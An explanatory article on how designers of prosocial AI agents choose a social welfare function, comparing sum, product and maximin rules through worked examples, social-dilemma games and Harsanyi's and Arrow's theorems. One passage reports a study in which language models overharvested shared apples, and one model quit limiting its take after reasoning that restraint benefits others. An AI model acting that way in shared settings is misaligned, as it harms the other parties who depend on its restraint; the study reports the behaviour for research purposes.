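# Choosing the social welfare function built into prosocial AI agents

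## What a social welfare function does inside an agent

A social welfare function is a rule that turns a list of individual outcomes into one score, so that whole situations can be ranked. The idea comes from welfare economics, which studies how the distribution of resources among people affects the well-being of the group. Designers of AI systems need such a rule whenever one system's behaviour affects several parties. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) analyses an AI agent that acts for several people at once. Their interests can conflict, so someone has to combine them into a single objective for the agent to pursue. The same is true for a prosocial agent, which is an AI agent whose training objective gives weight to the outcomes of others.

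A small example shows how much depends on the rule. Three people can receive the outcomes in one of three situations:

| Situation | Outcomes | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | **21** | 100 | 1 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 18 | **210** | 5 |
| C | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | 16.5 | about 166 | **5.5** |

The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's outcomes and ranks A highest. Nash welfare multiplies them and ranks B highest. It is sometimes defined as the geometric mean, which gives the same order. Maximin compares only the outcomes of the worst-off and ranks C highest. People can therefore agree on every number in the outcomes column and still disagree about which situation to choose.

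### Reward, return and policy

In a learning agent, those outcomes usually come from rewards. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, giving it a numerical reward after each step. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is a whole run of steps. Later rewards are often discounted, which makes the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each thing the agent may observe. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

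*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example with a corridor of three cells. A step succeeds with probability 0.8, the only reward is 1, for entering the last cell, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is to walk towards the last cell. Its expected return is about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the cell farthest from the reward. Although the reward comes only at the end, the expected return gives the agent a reason to take the first step.

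A single agent doesn't need a social welfare function, because the sum, product and minimum of one return all equal that return. Garrido-Merchán notes that this is why single-agent reinforcement learning avoids the normative questions. With several agents, each agent's learning keeps changing the conditions under which the others learn. Each outcome also gives a list of returns, and there is no single definition of a better list. Designers who broadcast one common reward to every agent don't have to compare lists. That reward is typically the total of everyone's rewards, however, and in that case they have already chosen the utilitarian sum.

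It also matters whether the function applies to the rewards at each step or to returns, which add up rewards over time. Suppose two agents take turns using a resource, receiving 2 and 0 at one step and 0 and 2 at the next. The worse-off agent gets 0 at every step, so a maximin rule applied step by step gives the arrangement the lowest possible score. Over both steps each agent receives 2, so the same rule applied to undiscounted returns gives a score of 2, with neither agent worse off. The choice makes no difference when the welfare function is a sum, since adding by step or by agent gives the same total. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies its welfare function to expected returns, and observes that a policy optimised for the step-by-step sum will generally not maximise the welfare of those returns.

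### Social dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest

In a social dilemma, each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. The smallest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with a total of 2 when 6 was available. That outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a designer who asks only that agents reach equilibrium has implicitly chosen the total of 2 over the total of 6.

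Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave a definition that also covers long games with many players. It sorts policies into cooperating and defecting ones and sets three conditions:

- Everyone earns more when all cooperate than when all defect.
- A cooperator earns more when all cooperate than when defectors exploit it.
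- Defecting beats cooperating either when few others cooperate (the authors call this fear) or when many do (greed), or in both cases.

They tested their agents on two grid-world games that became standard. In both, an agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple. The original version of each game has five agents, each of which sees only the map around it.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a separate river. At each step, waste enters the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apple growth slows in proportion to the waste and stops at high levels, and each episode starts with waste just above the level at which growth stops. Every agent can clear waste with a beam, but cleaning earns no reward and takes time away from eating apples, so each agent earns more if another does the cleaning.

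In Harvest, the probability that an empty cell regrows its apple depends only on how many apples remain within two cells of it: 0.05 per step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. An apple therefore takes about 20 steps to regrow in a full patch and about 200 with only one other apple nearby. A patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Over a 1,000-step episode, everyone eats more if everyone leaves some apples unpicked.

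Agents in both games also carry a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fires and 50 from the target's, while a miss has no penalty. These fines count toward the collective return, which is the total reward the group earns in an episode, so a group whose agents fine each other often can eat more apples and still have a low collective return.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, rebuilt Cleanup and Harvest to run on fast hardware and compared agents that had separate rewards with agents that shared a common reward. In Cleanup, agents with separate rewards earned a return of 0, while those with a common reward earned about 970. In the open-field version of Harvest, the returns were 67 and 420. They also found different motives for defecting in the two games. In Cleanup the motive was greed, because the river needs at least three cleaners, but once enough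 others are cleaning, an agent does better in the field. In open-field Harvest it was fear, because a single defector can eat the last apple in a patch and ruin it for the rest.

The games still challenge frontier language models. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on versions of both games with hidden rules that the models had to discover over five trials. Each agent saw only its own score. Every team exhausted the apples in every Harvest trial, and with nearly every model, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning in Cleanup. When five different models shared a Cleanup map, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped, and it earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In the mixed Harvest game, it stopped limiting how many apples it took, and wrote in one of its notes, "Apples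 held back mostly go to others".

### A ranking, a preference and a metric

Writers on these games use welfare functions in three easily confused ways. A function may be an impartial ranking of situations. It may be mixed up with a social preference, which is an agent's own objective when it depends on others' outcomes as well as the agent's. Or it may be a metric used only to judge results after training.

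Endriss and Maudet, in *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems*, separate the ranking from what any single agent wants. The designer first picks a ranking for the whole society of agents, then works out which trades each agent should accept so that the society moves up that ranking. In their example, Bob holds a glass worth 3 to him, and Mary holds a bottle of wine worth 7 to her. If they swap, Bob has 12 and Mary has 5. Under maximin, the swap is an improvement because the lowest outcome rises from 3 to 5. Mary would refuse it out of self-interest, and an agent told to accept only trades that narrow inequality would refuse it because the gap widens from 4 to 7. If agents instead accept any deal that raises the lowest outcome among those taking part, a sequence of such deals always ends at an allocation with the highest possible minimum.

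A social preference can rank the same options differently depending on who holds it. Suppose each person in the three-person example values their own outcome plus 0.4 times the average of the other two. The first person then scores A at 12.2, B at 9.2 and C at 7.7. The third person scores A at 5, B at 7.6 and C at 7.7, which reverses the order. The sum, the product and the minimum give the same scores even if the three people trade places. An additive preference of this kind has that property only when it gives each other person's outcome as much weight as one's own, which makes it the utilitarian sum.

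Most objectives that researchers give prosocial agents are social preferences. They include inequity aversion, which subtracts one penalty for being behind others and another for being ahead, and social value orientation, which expresses the weight on others as an angle. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) makes a related distinction between a person's subjective preferences and their ethical preferences, which are what the person would prefer on impersonal grounds.

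Agents that all have benevolent preferences can still produce an outcome that is low in an impartial ranking. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents in Cleanup on several social preferences and judged them by collective return, lowest individual return and Nash welfare in a geometric-mean form. The most productive group, whose agents gained whenever the others' average outcome rose, collected 1,530 apples. Its poorest agent earned nothing, and its two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Its Nash welfare was 70, although its agents averaged about 300 apples. A group with a form of inequity aversion collected about 12% fewer apples but split both the apples and the cleaning almost evenly, and its Nash welfare was 270.

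A team that uses a single metric to decide which trained system to keep is optimising that metric, whatever reward it used in training. Mohamed and colleagues tried many settings and selected the best ones once by collective return and once by Nash welfare. In Cleanup, the two criteria favoured different kinds of learner.

Sometimes the choice of metric changes little. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which scores language models' choices in game-like situations, reports only the utilitarian measure in its main results because the functions it tried gave largely the same results. The results differed in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to yield. The sum often ties mutual cooperation with an outcome in which only one player yields, while the product and the worst-off rule select mutual cooperation alone.

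### Why no technical result settles the choice

If a fourth situation gave the three people 5 each, all of them would do better under C, so a designer could drop it without any ethical argument. Economists call a situation Pareto optimal when no alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal. Going from A to B takes 3 from the first person and 4 from the second and gives 4 to the third. The disagreement is entirely about whether that is a good trade. Better measurement will not settle it, because the numbers are already exact, and a stronger optimiser will not either, because it needs the social welfare function before it can start.

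Mathematicians can derive a social welfare function from stated principles, which shows what one has to accept along with the function. The ethical judgement then lies in choosing the principles. *GTAlign* (2025), a method for training language-model assistants, scores an exchange by the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's welfare, and defends this with a list of requirements. One is that the score must be zero whenever either side's welfare is zero. A supporter of the utilitarian sum would reject this requirement, since it gives the same score to an exchange that is wonderful for the user and worthless for the model as to one that is worthless for both. Taken literally, it also conflicts with another requirement on the list, that the score must rise whenever one side gains and the other does not lose, because no gain to the user can raise the score while the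 model's welfare stays at zero.

The economist Abram Bergson's general concept of a social welfare function left the function's form open. Harsanyi's article describes that form as "freely chosen according to one's personal ethical (or political) value judgments". *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) repeats the point for AI agents. A designer can narrow the choice by considering the system's purpose. Endriss and Maudet compare a satellite that several owners have paid for together with an online marketplace whose agents owe each other nothing. An egalitarian rule seems apt for the satellite because each owner should get a fair share, while Pareto optimality may be all that anyone can ask of the marketplace. Someone could still accept this description of the satellite and prefer to maximize the sum of the owners' utilities.

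### The order of decisions

The choices depend on one another, so they have a rough order. A designer has to decide whose outcomes to count, and in what units, before comparing functions, because changing the units for one person can change which situation the sum or maximin ranks first. The designer then chooses the function and decides whether it enters training directly, as a common reward, or through a social preference in each agent's own objective, which also requires setting the preference's penalties or angle. Finally, the designer tests the agents in games like Cleanup and Harvest, or in something closer to the intended use, on metrics that somebody also has to choose.

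Two decisions involve people outside the engineering team. The first is who has the authority to set the weighting. The weighting is the function and its parameters, which together determine who counts, how much, and how the system treats inequality. This decision comes late in this order mainly because people need to know what there is to set, but a developer could reasonably make it much earlier. The second decision is how the people on the list can find out which weighting the agent uses.

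## Deciding whose outcomes count and on what scale

If the designer in the three-person example leaves the third person off the list, all three functions pick A, the situation in which that person's outcome is 1. The sums for A, B and C become 20, 13 and 11, the products 100, 42 and about 30, and the lowest outcomes 10, 6 and 5.5.

### Who is on the list

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) uses the term "standing" for the question of whose ethical views an AI should combine. A designer who combines outcomes has to consider the same candidates. In one of the article's examples, an autonomous car can drive faster to save its occupants time, or slower to save energy and spare almost everyone else some pollution. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming. If the car learns how to drive only from its occupants,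 it gives no weight to anyone outside it.

For a language-model assistant, the obvious people to count are those who use it and pay for it. Anthropic lists the "principals" of its model Claude as the company, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, adds that Claude should be helpful to society. To turn that into a score, a designer would still have to decide which third parties to include, such as the recipient of an email Claude drafted, and how much weight to give their outcomes relative to the user's.

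Some parties can't speak up for themselves. Baum points out that about a quarter of all people are under 15. Their parents look after their interests to some extent, but future generations have no such representatives and could vastly outnumber everyone alive. The question already arises in practice for animals, since robots manage livestock in some places. A robot that learns its values only from people could treat the animals as badly as people do, or worse.

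Designers must also decide whether the agent's own welfare counts. GTAlign's score treats the model's welfare the same way as the user's. Anthropic is more tentative. In a passage of Claude's constitution quoted by Fortune (2026), the company says it is "uncertain about whether or to what degree Claude has well-being", but that if Claude does have experiences such as satisfaction or discomfort, they matter to the company.

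Counting AIs raises a problem that counting people doesn't, because anyone with the hardware can copy software. Suppose the third party in the example is a program running as five identical copies. The sums become 25, 38 and 38.5, so the utilitarian choice changes from A to C. The Nash welfare choice changes from B to C, and the maximin choice remains C because extra copies don't change the lowest outcome. Baum sees a dilemma, since excluding AIs merely because they would outvote humans would arguably be unjust, but including them could give them control of the result.

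Baum also argues that designers can't leave the choice of whose outcomes count to the AI, because any procedure for deciding this has to start from somebody's input. In the United States, for example, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Who should choose the initial group is a question of authority, separate from who should be in it.

### What the numbers measure

In Cleanup and Harvest, the outcome is reward, and the designers set the value of an apple at 1 for every agent. This makes agents easy to compare for anyone who can see all the rewards, though the agents themselves often can't. But reward leaves out anything the designers didn't include. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that spends a whole episode clearing waste gets the same return as one that stands still.

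Outside games, outcomes are usually measured in money, but people differ in how much they can do with the same income. This depends on their health, where they live, how much crime there is, and what their society expects them to buy. In his Nobel lecture, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) gives the example of someone whose income is well above the poverty line but who needs expensive treatment such as kidney dialysis. An agent that applied maximin to incomes would put any healthy person who earned slightly less ahead of this patient.

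A designer could instead measure how far people get what they want, but the result depends on how the designer finds out what they want. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from how she drives will go fast, while one that asks her how she thinks she should drive will learn to save energy. There is some case for treating either preference as her real view.

It is also hard to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. One approach sets each person's worst option at 0 and their best at 1. On this scale, maximin switches from C to B in the three-person example, because B is the only option that is nobody's worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that expensive tastes are a problem for comparisons of this kind. Someone whom only luxuries can satisfy scores low on ordinary goods, so a rule that helps the lowest scorer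 will give that person the luxuries.

Sen's objection applies to both satisfied desires and happiness. People who have long been deprived often learn to want less and take pleasure in small achievements, so their scores rise while their circumstances stay the same. An agent using these scores would conclude that they needed little help. Happiness is also hard to compare between people, because each person experiences only their own.

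Sen prefers capabilities, meaning what a person is able to do and be. The philosopher John Rawls used primary goods, which are resources that are useful whatever one's aims. Both are easier to compare between people than feelings are, although a list of resources again misses differences in what people can do with them. Sen accepts different measures for different purposes. Income is often the quickest way to study severe deprivation, and famines often begin when one group's income collapses, even if the food supply doesn't fall.

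### Whether outcomes can be compared between people

Interpersonal comparability is the assumption that it makes sense to measure one person's gains or levels against another's. The original table took this for granted. Suppose the third person's outcomes arrive on a scale with units one-tenth the size, so that 1, 5 and 5.5 become 10, 50 and 55:

| Situation | Outcomes | Sum | Product | Worst-off |
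|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 1,000 | **10** |
| B | 7, 6, 50 | 63 | **2,100** | 6 |
| C | 5.5, 5.5, 55 | **66** | about 1,664 | 5.5 |

Nobody's life has changed, but the sum now ranks C first instead of A, and maximin ranks A first instead of C. The product still ranks B first, because the new units multiply all three products by ten.

If people report their own numbers, some will have a reason to rescale them. Under the sum, the third person can get C, their favourite, by exaggerating tenfold. Under maximin, understating can help instead, and the first person can get A by reporting a tenth of their true figures.

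**Arrow's theorem.** One response is to throw the numbers away and use only each person's ranking. The first two people rank the situations A, B, C, and the third ranks them C, B, A. These rankings would be the same if A gave the third person 4.9 instead of 1, so a rule that uses them alone can't tell a small sacrifice from a large one. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that such rules have a deeper problem. Arrow set five conditions:

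- The rule must handle every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It must give a complete ranking with no cycles.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking must put x above y.
- The group's order of x and y must depend only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's preferences may always decide the outcome.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting, for instance, can produce a cycle. If one person ranks the options x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

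Arrow had accepted the view, common among economists in the 1940s, that comparing different people's utilities is meaningless. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had mostly considered only full comparability or none. Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result remains even if we measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, as long as each person has a separate scale. Comparisons between people remove the impossibility, even if they only show who is worse off than whom. According to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech*, refusing to make comparisons avoids a difficult philosophical issue but makes it impossible to draw any interesting conclusions about inequality. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way around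 Arrow's result.

The comparisons needn't be exact. In Sen's example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even though we can't put everyone's feelings on one precise scale. Likewise, suppose the designer in the three-person example knows only that one of the third person's units is worth between half and one and a half of anyone else's. A has the largest sum across that whole range. B has the largest sum only if the third person's unit is worth between 1.75 and 4 of the others', and C only if it is worth more than 4. The designer therefore needs only a rough idea of the exchange rate to use the sum here.

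### From comparability to a function

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) turned this theory into a procedure for engineers who run shared systems such as power grids and roads, in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*. They use costs rather than benefits, so their version of maximin minimizes the largest cost, but the reasoning is the same for both.

Two of Arrow's conditions, restated for numerical outcomes, require the rule to respect unanimous preferences and to rank any two options using only people's outcomes in those two. Together with a technical continuity condition, they imply that the ranking depends only on the list of individual outcomes. This is a substantial commitment, because it means a broken promise or a violated right matters only if it affects someone's measured outcome.

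Next, the engineer decides which comparisons between people are meaningful. Any change to the numbers that preserves those comparisons must leave the ranking as it was, and this requirement eliminates most functions:

| What one can compare | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Levels: who is worse off | Any order-preserving rescaling, the same for everyone | Maximin |
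| Gains, but only within one person | A separate unit and zero for each person | Nash product of gains over a benchmark |
| Gains between people | A new common unit, with a separate zero for each person | A weighted sum |
| Levels and gains between people | A new common unit and zero | The average plus a term for inequality |

In the first row, replacing every outcome in the original example with its square root doesn't change who is worse off than whom, so maximin still picks C. But the largest sum is now B's rather than A's, by 7.33 to 7.32, so an engineer who can compare only levels has no basis for using the sum. In the third row, adding 10 to all the third person's outcomes doesn't change anyone's gains and losses. The sums become 31, 28 and 26.5, in the same order as before, but maximin switches from C to A.

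Comparability alone doesn't single out each function. Maximin needs an extra equity condition, because a rule that ranked situations by the best-off person would also pass the first row's test. In the second row, the two starting conditions leave no acceptable rule, as in Arrow's problem. Shilov and colleagues get the Nash product by relaxing the second condition, letting the ranking of two options also depend on a fixed benchmark outcome. The product's choice can change with that benchmark. In the third row, the weights become equal and give the utilitarian sum only if the engineer adds anonymity, the condition that swapping people's names makes no difference.

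The fourth row allows the widest range of rules. For example, a rule could take the average outcome and subtract a multiple of the gap between the average and the worst-off person's outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that narrows this range to two kinds of rule, the sum and a version of maximin that breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. The theorem assumes anonymity and a slightly stronger unanimity condition. It also assumes that people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking, and that the best-off person doesn't always get their way.

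**Sharing irrigation water.** Shilov and colleagues apply the procedure to farmers who share a water supply. More water helps every farmer, but the researchers judge it inappropriate to compare benefits between farmers because their crops, soils and seasons differ so much. This puts the case in the second row, so the procedure selects the Nash product. Because the farmers hold different water rights, the researchers drop anonymity and use each farmer's rights as the exponent on that farmer's term in the product. The benchmark is receiving no water, and each farm's benefit rises in proportion to the water it gets.

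The best allocation then divides the water among farmers in proportion to their rights. If one farmer holds two rights, another holds one, and 90 units are available, they get 60 and 30. How much each farm gains from a unit of water doesn't affect the allocation, so nobody has to measure it or can benefit from lying about it. Maximizing the unweighted sum would give all 90 units to whichever farm gained more per unit. Many places already divide water in proportion to rights, and the calculation gives a justification for doing so.

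The traffic example of Shilov and colleagues shows that the level of comparability is partly a value judgement. One can treat commuters' delays as fully comparable, on the grounds that everyone has 24 hours in a day, or as non-comparable, because some people accepted a long commute in exchange for a bigger house. One cannot choose between these views by measuring travel times. An engineer can also apply the procedure in reverse, by starting with the sum and asking what information, or what safeguards against false reports, would justify using it.

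If only gains are comparable, percentage differences between the sums are also not meaningful. In the original example the sums for A, B and C are 21, 18 and 16.5, which puts A 17% above B. Adding 10 to the third person's outcomes, which leaves every gain unchanged, reduces that figure to 11%. Ratios of gains are still meaningful. Moving from C to A achieves three times as much as moving from C to B, because the gains are 4.5 and 1.5 with either set of numbers. A percentage change in collective return is meaningful in Cleanup only because a reward of zero means the same for every agent.

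Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even with comparable levels and gains, the available rules have to ignore a range of distributional issues. For example, a rule in the fourth row can't give special weight to people below a fixed poverty line, because adding the same amount to everyone's numbers would lift some people over the line. A designer who wants such a line needs a zero point that means something in itself.

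### Over what span to apply the function

Maximin can leave everyone worse off if an agent applies it to one decision at a time. Suppose an agent makes two decisions that affect the same two people. The first is between payoffs of (3, 3) and (2, 6), and the second is between (3, 3) and (6, 2). Under maximin, the agent picks (3, 3) both times, so each person gets a total of 6. If it had picked the other option both times, each would have gotten 8.

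Rawls's difference principle permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Franke (2024), in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, argues that algorithms applying this principle locally don't ensure fairness across society. A published response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees on this point. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, argue more generally that two unfair distributions can cancel out and two fair ones can add up to an unfair result.

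When the decisions are independent, maximizing the sum in each one also maximizes the overall sum. The same isn't true of the Nash product. An agent maximizing it in each decision does choose well in the example, because (2, 6) has a product of 12 and (3, 3) has a product of 9. But if the unequal options were (1, 8) and (8, 1), each with a product of 8, the agent would choose (3, 3) twice and end at (6, 6) when (9, 9) was available.

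Applying maximin to each decision separately still has an advantage, because it protects people who would otherwise lose every time. If the second unequal option were (2, 6) again, taking both would give (4, 12), leaving the first person with 4 instead of 6. Whether this protection is worth the smaller total depends on whether the same people keep losing, which is hard to know when several systems, built by different companies, affect the same person.

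Keeping a running total for each person doesn't fully solve the problem. At the first decision the totals are zero, so the agent still takes (3, 3) unless it can predict the second decision. It also needs a rule for how far back to count. Shilov and colleagues mention a traffic controller that could prioritize vehicles that have already been delayed. Applying the same idea over a lifetime would require records that an assistant handling a single conversation doesn't have.

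### When people discount the future differently

Adding up returns over time requires a discount factor, and the people an agent acts for may not share one. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who own a hotel that earns them $3 million each a year. They can expand it once, which costs them $1 million each that year and raises their earnings to $6 million each from the next year on. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so a dollar next year is worth about 67 cents to her and 33 cents to him. Alice would expand immediately and Bob never would.

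| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.0 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| After one year | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| After two years | 9.9 | 4.2 | **14.1** |
| After three years | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14.0 |
| Never | 9.0 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The sum is highest if they wait two years, which is neither owner's first choice. This is because Bob discounts the future more steeply than Alice does. Seen from the start, a dollar in year two counts four times as much for her as for him, so by then her preference outweighs his.

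The agent therefore needs to remember how many years have passed, even though the hotel looks the same each year. If it recalculated from scratch every year, it would always decide to wait two more years and would never expand. Choosing at random each year, with well-chosen odds, gives about 13.7, which is better than expanding at once or never but worse than counting. The paper proves that counting steps is always enough to reach the best sum, and gives an efficient way to find such a strategy when the discount factors aren't too close together. It also cites a 2023 result by Pitis that no ordinary reward function, one that depends only on the current state and action, can represent a combination of objectives with different time preferences. So a designer can't just broadcast a common reward and rely on a standard learning method to optimize it.

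The choice of units matters here too. If Alice and Bob never expand, they receive the same income, but Alice scores 9 and Bob 4.5. Adding their scores therefore gives more weight to Alice, who is more patient. If the designer rescales the scores so that a steady $3 million a year counts equally for both, the best time to expand moves from two years to three. The discount factors are also uncertain. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which estimates of people's annual discount rates ran from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worthless. Much of that spread seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates.

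## Adding up everyone's outcomes

Once a designer has a list of people and a common scale for their outcomes, the simplest way to combine the outcomes is to add them up. This utilitarian sum also has probably the strongest theoretical defence of any social welfare function, mainly because of two articles by the economist John Harsanyi. Welfare economists in the early 1950s mostly assumed that everyone knew exactly what each option would bring, but Harsanyi asked how society should rank risky options, as *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018) recounts.

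Both arguments use expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. It gives every outcome a number, its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The numbers come from a person's preferences between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a strawberry and a coin flip for a banana or a coconut, the strawberry's utility is halfway between those of the banana and the coconut.

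### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, derived moral judgements from the choices of someone who doesn't know which member of society they will be. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, set out the premises:

- One prospect is morally at least as good as another if a rational, sympathetic observer with an equal chance of being anyone would like it at least as much.
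- The observer is rational, which means following expected utility theory.
- The observer is sympathetic, which means that when they imagine being someone, they take on that person's tastes and rank prospects by how good they are for that person.

In the three-person example, the observer has a one-in-three chance of each person's outcome. If the outcomes are utilities on one scale, A has an expected utility of (10 + 10 + 1)/3 = 7, B has 6 and C has 5.5. The average gives the same order as the sum whenever the number of people is fixed, so the observer chooses as a utilitarian would. (Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would protect the worst-off.)

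Harsanyi's argument requires the observer to treat the chance of being someone else like any other risk. According to *Generalized utilitarianism and Harsanyi's impartial observer* (2010), an observer who distinguishes accidents of birth from the risks people face in their lives can accept similar axioms and still take fairness into account.

The main objection is that real people don't face the observer's gamble. The observer accepts a one-in-three risk of getting 1 in return for a two-in-three chance of getting 10. The third person in A never had that chance and gets 1 while the others get 10. Rawls objected that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." *Separateness of persons*, an essay defending utilitarianism, replies that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts that one person may be made worse off for another's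 benefit.

The objection is harder to answer when small benefits to many people outweigh serious harm to one. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room. Sparing Jones an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. If there are enough viewers, leaving Jones in pain produces the higher total.

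The philosopher Derek Parfit used a different case to defend adding up small benefits. Just over a million people face a series of choices, one for each person. In each choice, they can give that person an extra year of life or give everyone else an extra minute. Each person gains one year if they always choose the year, and about two years if they always choose the minutes. Everyone does better with the minutes because each person takes a turn as the one who would have received the year. If Jones were in the transmitter room every week, repeating the choice would only make things worse for Jones.

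### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, does without the observer. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, it also has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking does too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and it is better overall if it is also better for someone. This is a Pareto condition applied to gambles.

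These premises imply that the overall ranking is given by a weighted sum of individual utilities. For example, suppose Ann and Bob may each win a prize. In one prospect, a coin flip decides whether both win or neither does. In the other, it decides which of them wins. Each has a 50% chance of winning either way, so by the third premise the two prospects are equally good. Let V be the overall score of a result, with V(neither) = 0. By the second premise, a prospect's score is the average of its results' scores, so half of V(both) equals half of V(Ann only) plus half of V(Bob only). Therefore V(both) = V(Ann only) + V(Bob only). By a similar step, each person's part of the score is proportional to that person's utility.

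These premises rule out maximin and the Nash product, even though they sound mild. Suppose an agent can give two people 3 units of utility each for certain, or flip a coin to decide which of them gets 8 and which gets 0. Both people prefer the coin flip, because it gives each an expected utility of 4. But an agent that maximizes either the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off or the expected product of the two utilities chooses the certain option, because the coin flip always leaves someone with 0.

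A designer can avoid this by applying maximin to each person's expected outcome, which gives the coin flip a score of 4. But once the coin has landed, somebody has 0, so the agent would prefer to flip it again, which violates the second premise.

Someone who cares about equality for its own sake can reject the third premise instead, because the coin flip is sure to produce a large inequality even though neither person knows in advance who will lose. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the philosopher Greaves mentions this as a principled reason for doubting the premise. But *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of this premise, the Pareto condition, still produce a rule close to a weighted sum.

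The theorem has become a standard justification for adding up people's utilities in AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how researchers use it to argue that a system serving many people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, and criticizes this approach on practical, political and foundational grounds. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the theorem to motivate a reward function that adds up users' utilities, for language models that learn from human feedback. The paper acknowledges that its utilities are for definite outcomes rather than gambles, but the theorem's proof depends on gambles.

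### What the utilities measure

Sen doubted that the theorem's utilities measure welfare, since they come from people's attitudes to risk. Suppose everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. They would then prefer 5 units of well-being for certain to a coin flip for 10 or nothing, because the certain option has a utility of about 2.24 and the coin flip has an expected utility of about 1.58. The sum of these utilities is higher when two people have 5 units each than when one has 10 and the other has none, although total well-being is the same.

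If the outcomes in the three-person example are amounts of well-being, adding up their square roots puts B just ahead of A, and all of Harsanyi's premises still hold. Philosophers call this kind of rule prioritarian, because an extra unit of well-being counts for more when it goes to someone who has less.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would be acting as a utilitarian but using terminology that hid it. Greaves largely takes Harsanyi's side and calls Sen's criticism "a semantic storm in a teacup". On this view, "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one.

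Even if the dispute is about words, a designer has to decide which numbers to add. The theorem supports adding up utilities, but money and user ratings may not be utilities. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem links how we should treat inequality in well-being with how we should treat risk in well-being. If people should be neutral about risk, the sum of well-being is correct, and if they should be cautious, the worse-off get priority. Games avoid part of this problem because an agent that learns to maximize its expected return treats the return as a utility by construction, whether or not the agent has any welfare.

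### Putting the sum into a reward

The direct way to train agents on the sum is a common reward, also called a team reward. The alternative is for each agent to keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents. Its new reward is

R′ᵢ = s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

When s = 1/n, every agent gets the average reward, which is the team reward again. With seven agents and s = 0.25, an agent keeps 25% of its own reward and receives 12.5% of each other agent's, so its own apple is worth twice as much to it as another agent's.

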